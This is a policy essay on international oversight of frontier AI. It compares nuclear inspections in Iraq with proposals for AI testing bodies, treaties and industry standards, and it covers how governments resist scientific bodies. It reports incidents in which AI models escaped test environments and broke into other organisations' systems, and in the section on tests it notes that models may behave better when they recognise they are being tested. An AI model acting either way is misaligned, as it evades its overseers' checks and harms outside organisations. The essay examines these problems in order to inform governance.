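Iraq passed its IAEA inspections throughout the 1980s while secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in buildings on a site the inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors had access only to what Iraq declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they dismantled the programme before leaving in 1998.

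Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, under a resolution that gave it a "final opportunity" to disarm. The IAEA, led by Mohamed ElBaradei, covered nuclear weapons, and a separate UN commission led by Hans Blix covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The aluminium tubes that American officials believed were for enriching uranium were probably for rockets. Documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were fakes.

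Blix was less definite. Iraq hadn't accounted for chemical and biological agents that it said it had destroyed, and he thought the remaining work would take months. The American and British governments said that Iraq had to prove it had disarmed and had failed to do so. France, Russia and Germany wanted the inspectors to continue. The United States, Britain and Spain couldn't get a majority on the Council for a new resolution and withdrew it on 17 March. The invasion began three days later. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

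On the nuclear question, the inspectors had good access, used sound tests and reached the right finding. Their finding didn't settle whether to go to war, and stronger formal powers for ElBaradei would hardly have changed this, because the governments that went to war didn't wait for the Council's decision either. People who design inspection bodies usually worry that governments will fail to act on a violation, but in Iraq two governments acted on a nuclear violation that the inspectors had looked for and not found. Much also depended on who had the burden of proof, since the same incomplete accounts of old chemical weapons justified more inspections if the accusers had to prove their case, and war if Iraq did.

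### Access to AI models

AI testers have weaker access than nuclear inspectors, who can physically examine an enrichment plant, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out.

Testers also need different kinds of access for different questions. Scholefield and colleagues distinguish "black-box" access, in which the tester enters questions like any other user, from deeper access to a model's internal workings, which can include permission to retrain it. Deeper access exposes trade secrets and possibly dangerous knowledge, so researchers they cite want to limit it to public testers with security clearances.

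Belfield describes a proposal for checking whether chips are busy without full access to them. Auditors would send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. Like the sealed seismic boxes of 1962, this would not require the host to admit foreigners. A chip that doesn't answer in time is in use and may be training an undeclared model, but the auditor can't tell from the delay what it is running.

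National AI safety institutes have done most of the testing so far. Belfield's 2024 list of members of their international network had ten countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, plus the EU's AI Office. China wasn't a member. The American and British institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic that year. Governments can stop such cooperation. CNA reports that the Trump administration had been blocking American companies from giving the British institute early access, and lifted the block on 11 October 2026.

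### The scientists' registry of failures

The *October 2026 Open Letter from the Scientific Community on AI and Cybersecurity* responded to incidents in which AI models got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. It asks companies first to disconnect ("airgap") models capable of cyberattacks from the internet. The international body it proposes would standardise safer ways to reconnect them. Companies would have to report every containment failure to the body, and the reports would eventually become public. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* counts 463 signatories.

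The letter's request covers the test and the finding, but it has no provision for the body to enter a laboratory or stop a model. It answers none of the four control questions and only calls for consultation with governments and a wide range of experts. It says companies "must" report, which would take a law or treaty, since a company has little reason to volunteer an embarrassing failure.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who signed the letter, compared the body to independent air-accident investigators, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*. Such investigators are a good model for a body with no power to stop anyone. The American ones, for instance, can't ground an aircraft. They publish a cause and a recommendation, and the aviation regulator has to reply within 90 days. The AI body would need a regulator to receive its recommendations,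 and no international one exists.

### Hassabis's plan and the companies' version

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for chemistry, published a plan for a stronger body on 14 July 2026. As Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes it, the United States would set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. It would work in stages:

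1. The body chooses benchmarks and updates them regularly. Any model that scores high enough counts as "frontier", whatever country it comes from, and the rest are exempt.
2. Developers voluntarily hand over frontier models up to 30 days before release, for tests of cyber, biological and other dangers, including signs of deception.
3. Once the tests prove reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.
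4. If the danger is serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown among the leading companies.

Developers would help design the tests at first, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that Hassabis wants a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Industry would provide most of the money, and the federal government would oversee the body.

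A board like that would come close to being scientist-led, but it would be an American institution with foreign reach. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* casts doubt on whether companies elsewhere would submit to it, because the plan gives them no reason to except access to the American market. A Chinese developer that sells little in the United States could ignore the tests. China has called for a global organisation open to every country.

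Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Shortly before, in June, an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no rules to go by, Axios recounts. The American government thus already had the power to stop a model, but no agreed test for deciding when to use it.

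The federal version then stalled, and the companies went ahead without it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had held working-group meetings since July, according to etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the leading developers had to create a standards body even if the government didn't support one. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

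Most of the other details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that the three hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors, but that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

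Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not decided whether their proposed joint AI safety body would test models itself, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*. They had approached two possible chief executives, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, both former White House officials.

This version would be weaker than the comparison with FINRA suggests. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law, and it can expel them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. The Standards Authority would have no such law behind it, so a company that disliked its finding could leave and release the model anyway.

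### A treaty with a conditional pause

Scholefield and colleagues' conditional AI safety treaty is the only one of the four plans designed from the start to stop models in more than one country. Government AI institutes would test models above the treaty's computing threshold during development, at intervals the institutes approved. They could also ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is below a stated level. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the member states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models, and it would make no exception for an international laboratory.

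Testing during development is an important difference from Hassabis's plan. The break-ins that alarmed the scientists in October happened while companies were testing their own models, so an examination 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent them.

The institutes would have the final say on the finding and, in effect, on the decision to stop. States would still do the enforcing, and a state that valued its lead could delay. The finding might also be less international than it looks, because research cited by Scholefield and colleagues suggests that institutes may get deep access only to models developed in their own country. The American institute would then judge American models and a Chinese one would judge Chinese models, and each would have to accept the other's results. The IAEA avoids this by sending inspectors of other nationalities. Scholefield and colleagues suggest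 an international institution for inspections, partly to reduce suspicion between states, but don't make it a condition.

Belfield's International AI Agency, which would grow out of the same network of institutes, would have a stronger means of enforcement, because only countries that met its safeguards could import the most advanced chips. That could work well against a country that buys its chips abroad, but much less well against the United States, whose companies design most of them.

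| | October letter | Hassabis's body | Standards Authority | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | Open | Open, but independent members have a majority on the board | Apparently the three companies | Governments, through their institutes |
| Who approves the findings | Open | The body | Undecided | The institutes |
| Who pays | Open | Mostly industry | Not announced | Probably governments |
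| Who can overrule them | Open | The federal overseer | No government; companies could leave | States, by not enforcing a pause |
| Power to stop | None | Later, over releases in the United States | Not set out | Over development, through member states |

Narrower powers may arrive sooner. In November 2026 an expert group convened by California's governor recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The same month six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed a "Paris call". In it, the companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut down their own systems when things go wrong. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the American and Chinese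 governments, Google and Meta hadn't signed, and it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises.

### Engineering failures and industry money

Yann LeCun blames the recent incidents on engineering failures, and the October letter's signatories partly agree. They accept that the incidents can be seen as an "irresponsible lapse" in ordinary security that stronger test environments would have prevented, but they also want research on making models more predictable.

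If LeCun is right, the case for the body the letter proposes is as strong as before, since air-accident investigators mostly study engineering failures. Rules about containment are also easier to check than rules about what a model can do, because an inspector can establish whether a computer has an internet connection without settling any argument about the model it runs. LeCun's view is a stronger objection to the treaty, because a country would give up a great deal by letting outsiders pause its most advanced projects, and a series of badly configured test environments doesn't justify that.

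Other critics complain that the large companies want regulation because it suits them. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that these companies can easily afford auditors and safety teams, but smaller rivals and developers of open models can't. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has called the large companies' safety campaign a "moat" strategy. AI Central points out that the voluntary accord the companies signed at the White House in September falls short of what they had been demanding in public.

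Those two criticisms concern different dangers, since standards can be too expensive for newcomers to meet or too weak to restrain the founders. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier removes much of the burden on newcomers, though a small company that reached the frontier would face tests its larger competitors had helped to write. Weak standards are the more serious danger for the Standards Authority, because the companies under examination would probably choose its management and pay for its work. Compulsory membership, a levy the companies couldn't withhold and a government that could reject weak rules would all help. The companies could adopt an independent board without waiting for Washington to act.

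### Whether a test can justify a pause

Existing tests are a poor basis for declaring a model safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute as conceding that its evaluations can't certify this. Results vary with the testers' methods, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that can't answer questions about making a pathogen probably won't help anyone make one, but a model that can answer them may still be of little use to an amateur in a laboratory. He suggests working out what evidence would persuade policymakers to act, then designing tests to provide it, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts get further with the model than without it.

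An unreliable test can still support a decision if governments have said what level of risk they want to avoid. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 frontier models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 140 models, of which 45, or about one in three, are dangerous. Of the 860 it clears, five, or 0.6%, are dangerous. If governments have decided to stop any model with more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and assume that every dangerous model would cause one, they should stop the flagged models and allow the rest, even though about two-thirds of the models they stop will be safe.

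Now suppose the test catches only half of the dangerous models. Among those it clears, 2.8% are dangerous, so passing the test is no longer enough for release under the same rule. Nobody knows the real figures for AI. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use, which would make the miss rate higher than the testers think.

The burden of proof therefore matters as much for AI as it did for Iraq. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, want developers to supply positive evidence of safety, as operators do in other high-risk industries. America's nuclear regulator, for example, aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. Reactor engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates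 of pumps and valves. AI developers have no comparable record, so strictly requiring proof of safety would, for now, stop nearly every frontier model.

A temporary pause needs less evidence than a ban, since a mistaken pause delays the developer by a few weeks and testers can use the time to investigate. But the conditional treaty sets no time limit on a pause, so a developer could wait indefinitely for a test that nobody yet knows how to design.

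## How governments keep or take back control

A treaty that lets scientists pause AI projects works only if governments sign it, obey it and stay in it. A government that dislikes a scientific body can usually resist it without disputing its findings. The government can refuse to join, keep information from the scientists, withdraw its money or membership, remove the person in charge, or take the subject to another forum. Governments have done all five, and some of the reasons they gave were good.

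### Refusing to join

Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, led the American delegation to an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that countries have different needs and should make their own rules, and that rules built around speculative risks protect leading companies and shut out developing countries. He also warned that governments could use centralised controls for tyranny. Computer Weekly reported that at the previous summit, in Paris, Vice President Vance promised that American AI would not be "co-opted into a tool for authoritarian censorship".

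Kratsios offered an export programme as an alternative. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes how the programme would combine American technology with products from other countries' own AI companies, and add new financing and a corps of technical volunteers.

His point about incumbents is a fair objection to expensive licensing rules, but not to a panel that only writes reports. Yet the United States was one of the two countries that voted that month against the members of the UN's AI panel. According to TRT World, Guterres told the same summit that clearer evidence would let regulators replace blunt restrictions with targeted safeguards. That might have appealed to a government that dislikes heavy regulation, but the United States probably feared that assessment would lead to regulation, as the panel's American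 critics had argued since 2023.

The refusal was also selective, since the United States seems to object to institutions more than to statements. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that the United States and China both signed the summit's non-binding declaration, although the United States had refused to sign the one in Paris.

Most governments have been moving the other way. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in an interview for Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September 2026, up from about 50 the year before. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed Norway and Finland's call to control frontier AI models, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*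 (2026).

### Keeping information secret

In the summer of 1946, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act while American diplomats at the UN were offering to put atomic energy under international control. The act restricted nearly all information about designing bombs and making their materials, no matter who produced it. It cut off even Britain and Canada, whose scientists had worked on the bomb.

The US government had a good reason for secrecy, which was to stop other countries from building bombs, but secrecy achieved less than its supporters hoped. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies, and Britain tested its own in 1952. Secrecy did more to limit who could argue about policy at home. In October 1949 the government's scientific advisers on atomic energy unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months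 later, and the public couldn't read the advice until the 1970s.

Companies hold most of the secrets about AI. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. Government agencies hold other secrets. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and it could not reasonably publish the questions.

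The UN's AI panel depends on what companies and agencies choose to release. In November 2026 Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Confidential access could provide some of what is withheld. IAEA inspectors see commercially sensitive details of enrichment plants and must keep them confidential. An AI body could work the same way, but outsiders would then have to take more of its conclusions on trust.

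### Withdrawing money and membership

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw the United States from 66 international organisations. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 31 UN bodies and 35 others, including the IPCC, its counterpart for biodiversity (IPBES), the 1992 climate convention and a centre in Ukraine founded to give former weapons scientists peaceful work. The IAEA and the ozone treaty aren't on the list. A country can't resign from a UN department while it remains in the UN. For UN bodies, withdrawal means the United States stops taking part or paying as far as the law permits.

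The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) argues mainly that many of these bodies promote climate policies and global governance that conflict with American sovereignty, and that taxpayers have spent billions on them with little return. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* puts the IPCC's operating budget at about $9 million a year, so the objection to climate policy is a better explanation than cost for the US decision to leave the panel.

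American participation had already started to break down. Before the IPCC's February 2025 session in Hangzhou, reports emerged that the US government had barred its officials from attending and had ended a contract for the staff who supported one of the working groups. The US absence was the country's first in the IPCC's history, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*.

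The IPCC's trust fund has shrunk by roughly 30% in recent years, partly because it lost American funding. Around the time of the Bonn climate talks in June 2026, an IPCC representative said the organisation had received only 19% of its approved budget for the year, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. Other members could afford to replace the American contribution, so their own late or missing payments also contribute to the shortage.

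Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, said in the spring that he had no "existential angst" about the panel's funding and expected it to last through 2029 in all but the worst cases. But Carbon Brief heard that the budget governments approved in December lets work continue only until the March session in Singapore.

A government that leaves also loses influence. Bloomberg Law's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) suggested that European countries and China could take larger roles after the United States missed the March meeting in Bangkok. American scientists have kept some influence. When their government stopped nominating authors in 2025, a group of American universities organised nominations through a scientific society.

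### Removing people

A government can also keep an institution and change who runs it. Three removals show how differently this can work.

| | J. Robert Oppenheimer, 1954 | Robert Watson, 2002 | José Bustani, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Consultant to the US Atomic Energy Commission | Chair of the IPCC | Head of the chemical weapons organisation (OPCW) |
| Stated reason | Defects of character and Communist associations | The case for a chair from a developing country | Mismanagement and lost confidence |
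| Vote | 2–1 against him on a review board, then 4–1 on the Commission | 76 for Rajendra Pachauri, 49 for Watson, 7 for a third candidate | 48–7 for dismissal, with 43 abstentions |
| Later ruling | The energy secretary cancelled the decision in 2022 | None | A tribunal set the dismissal aside in 2003 |

Oppenheimer had chaired the committee that opposed the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his security clearance, so he could no longer read the papers he was supposed to advise on. The review board found him loyal but criticised his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The Commission dropped that criticism and denied him clearance mainly because of his friendships with Communists and lies he admitted telling security officers. Henry Smyth, the only scientist among the commissioners, voted to restore his clearance.

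J. Robert Oppenheimer's contract had one day left, so the US Atomic Energy Commission could have just stopped consulting him. Instead it revoked his security clearance, which also warned other advisers. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm cancelled the decision 55 years after his death, finding that the Commission had broken its own rules. She didn't rule on whether he should have had a clearance.

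Robert Watson lost the chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in an election, so he had no legal complaint. In February 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil had sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have him replaced. The American government then backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist. Many developing countries had their own reasons to want a chair from the developing world, so the American campaign may not have decided the vote.

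If replacing Watson with Pachauri as chair was meant to soften the IPCC's findings, it failed. In 2001, under Watson, the IPCC judged it "likely" (a chance above 66%) that people had caused most of the recent warming. In 2007, under Pachauri, it raised this to "very likely" (above 90%). Hundreds of authors write the reports, so changing the chair has little effect on the text.

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, ran an organisation whose scientists and engineers inspect chemical plants. Its members had reappointed him without opposition in 2000, for a term that would have lasted until 2005. He was trying to persuade Iraq to join, which would have brought in inspectors while Washington was considering a war. He said this was why the United States wanted him out. American officials denied it and accused him of poor management. They first sought a vote of no confidence from the executive council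 in March 2002, but fell short of the required two-thirds. A special conference of all the members dismissed him in April, with the votes of fewer than half of the countries that took part, because abstentions didn't count.

The International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears staff complaints from many international bodies, ruled that an organisation can't dismiss its head merely because members have lost confidence in him. It awarded him pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 in damages. The ruling established a useful principle, but it came after the invasion of Iraq, when his successor had been in office for a year, and it didn't return him to his job.

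### Using another channel

Governments can bypass a scientific body by holding talks elsewhere. They can reasonably argue that a smaller group moves faster, keeps secrets better and includes the parties with the power to make changes.

In September 2026 Trump urged the world to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Four days after the article, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are separately planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

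In October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". By early December that appointment was the accord's clearest result, and none of the six companies appeared to have published an auditor's findings under the accord. An accord like this can still be useful if it gets companies to adopt controls they would otherwise put off, but nobody outside the company has a duty to act if an auditor finds a serious problem.

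U.S. and Chinese officials also met directly in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk. *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists delegates from three American and six Chinese government and party bodies, but no independent scientists. The talks didn't resume under that format, but in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN panel couldn't have proposed this, since its mandate excludes military AI.

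The United States and China opened a new AI dialogue in 2026. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, American officials announced a channel for AI incidents and said the next exchange would take place by November. They called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Analysts told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that AI poses a shared risk to the two countries, but competition looms. By early December, neither government appeared to have published any agreement on testing or limits. The incident channel would be worth having even without such an agreement, provided officials on both sides answer it.

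### The call from Bridgetown

At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, Guterres made the more ambitious request that governments develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that lack the means to apply it (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

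Gill had said beforehand that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it was neither a treaty nor regulation. Its lack of legal force makes it easier to accept and leaves the meaning of "oversight" unclear. An overseer without legal powers can examine only what a government or company agrees to show. The UN and Barbados didn't plan a negotiated outcome, and the discussions left out military uses. The summit's *Bridgetown Call to Action* urged more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, which is easier to support than outside scrutiny of American and Chinese developers.

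The organisers expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts to attend. By early December, neither government appeared to have publicly committed to the framework. Washington's position since February suggests it would refuse, at least if the framework includes an international overseer. Beijing supports a global AI organisation in principle, but that doesn't commit it to letting outsiders test Chinese models. The day after the summit, Guterres told the Security Council that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carried the greatest responsibility, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

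AI companies are divided over whether to slow down. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in September. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta want to keep going at full speed, The Express Tribune reports. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, and he took this as a sign that the industry didn't need a joint slowdown, according to ETV Bharat. But a company that delays its own model can't make a less careful rival do the same. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", though he also wanted it to spread faster in poorer countries.

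President Macron of France suggested that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris call to gain access to markets. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. This pressure could work on companies that need European customers, even if their own governments stay out.

Guterres's term ends in December 2026, before the deadline, and in late November the UN still hadn't selected a successor. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue that continuing his work on AI will be a key task for his successor. The United States and China can each veto a candidate for the post. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other 14 members of the Security Council supported him.

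### Designs that lower resistance

The most common way to reassure governments is to give a body a narrow mandate, as in Gill's promise of cooperation without "a single model." The UN's AI panel can't recommend policy, and UN members created it without a vote. The ozone panels deal with a short list of chemicals, and the United States stayed in the ozone treaty but left the IPCC, even though the IPCC doesn't recommend policies either. A narrow mandate seems to help when governments already accept a body's purpose, but much less when they dislike what its findings imply.

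Fixed terms reassure governments that an appointee they dislike will leave on a known date. They also protect the appointee, though Bustani's case shows that someone removed early may receive only compensation. Renewable terms give appointees who want another term a reason to please the governments that vote on it. In 2010, judges at the European Court of Human Rights moved from renewable six-year terms to single nine-year terms, a change meant to strengthen their independence. A scientific body could easily do the same.

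Money is harder to protect. The IPCC relies on voluntary contributions, so a government can stop paying without breaking any rule. Compulsory dues are better, but large contributors to the UN have often paid late or withheld part of what they owed. An endowment would avoid having to ask governments for money every year. At a 4% return, a body with the IPCC's annual budget of $9 million would need an endowment of $225 million.

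A levy on industry is another possibility. The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills collect money directly from companies and other bodies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. Governments report how much oil each one receives but don't normally pay. A similar levy on large data centres could support AI testing, as long as the companies had no say over how the testers spent the money.

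Governments may also find it easier to accept a consequence before they know who will suffer it. The tuna rules work this way, and so did one part of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The Security Council lifted its sanctions but agreed that they would return 30 days after a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's friends couldn't use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

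Britain, France and Germany used the trigger in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China declared this invalid, and Iran rejected it. The trigger bypassed the veto, the issue that had divided Baruch and Gromyko, but it couldn't make governments enforce the sanctions. Politicians also decided when to use it, whereas an AI treaty could tie its trigger to a test result.

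A treaty that starts with a few states doesn't have to wait for the most reluctant one. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and about two dozen governments signed the ozone treaty on its first day in 1987. Both later gained many more members, but they started with the countries that mattered most. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Antarctic Treaty, and the United States, the largest CFC producer, signed the ozone treaty. The ozone treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. The members of a small AI agreement without the United States or China could develop tests and train inspectors, but they would have little control over most frontier developers unless they also limited access to their markets.

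### The case for leaving governments the final say

These designs make a body harder to ignore or dismantle, which isn't always an improvement. In democracies, governments answer to the people who will live with a decision. Scientists also make mistakes. The experts at Geneva in 1958 overestimated how well their system could identify underground explosions, and a treaty that gave them the final say could have made the error hard to correct. When governments keep control, voters can reverse a bad choice. Robert Dahl made that a condition for handing decisions to specialists. After the American withdrawals, the head of the UN climate convention, Simon Stiell, said that "the doors remain open" for the country to return, according to IISD's *US Withdraws from 65 International Organizations, UN Agencies*.

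There is a strong argument for letting governments overrule scientists in public. A government that can do this has much less reason to suppress advice or dismiss the adviser, and voters can't judge a decision if they don't know what advice their government rejected. Truman had the right to build the hydrogen bomb against his advisers' wishes, but Americans had little chance to hear the advisers' case before he decided. A government could keep the final say but be required to publish the advice, with secrets removed, and explain why it disagreed.

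The democratic case is also weaker across borders. Barbadians can't vote out an American or Chinese president, though an AI system from either country could damage their banks. When an interviewer asked Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, she said it should be a condition of the sale. Her proposal would leave the final say with an elected government, but it wouldn't stop an attack by a model Barbados had never bought.
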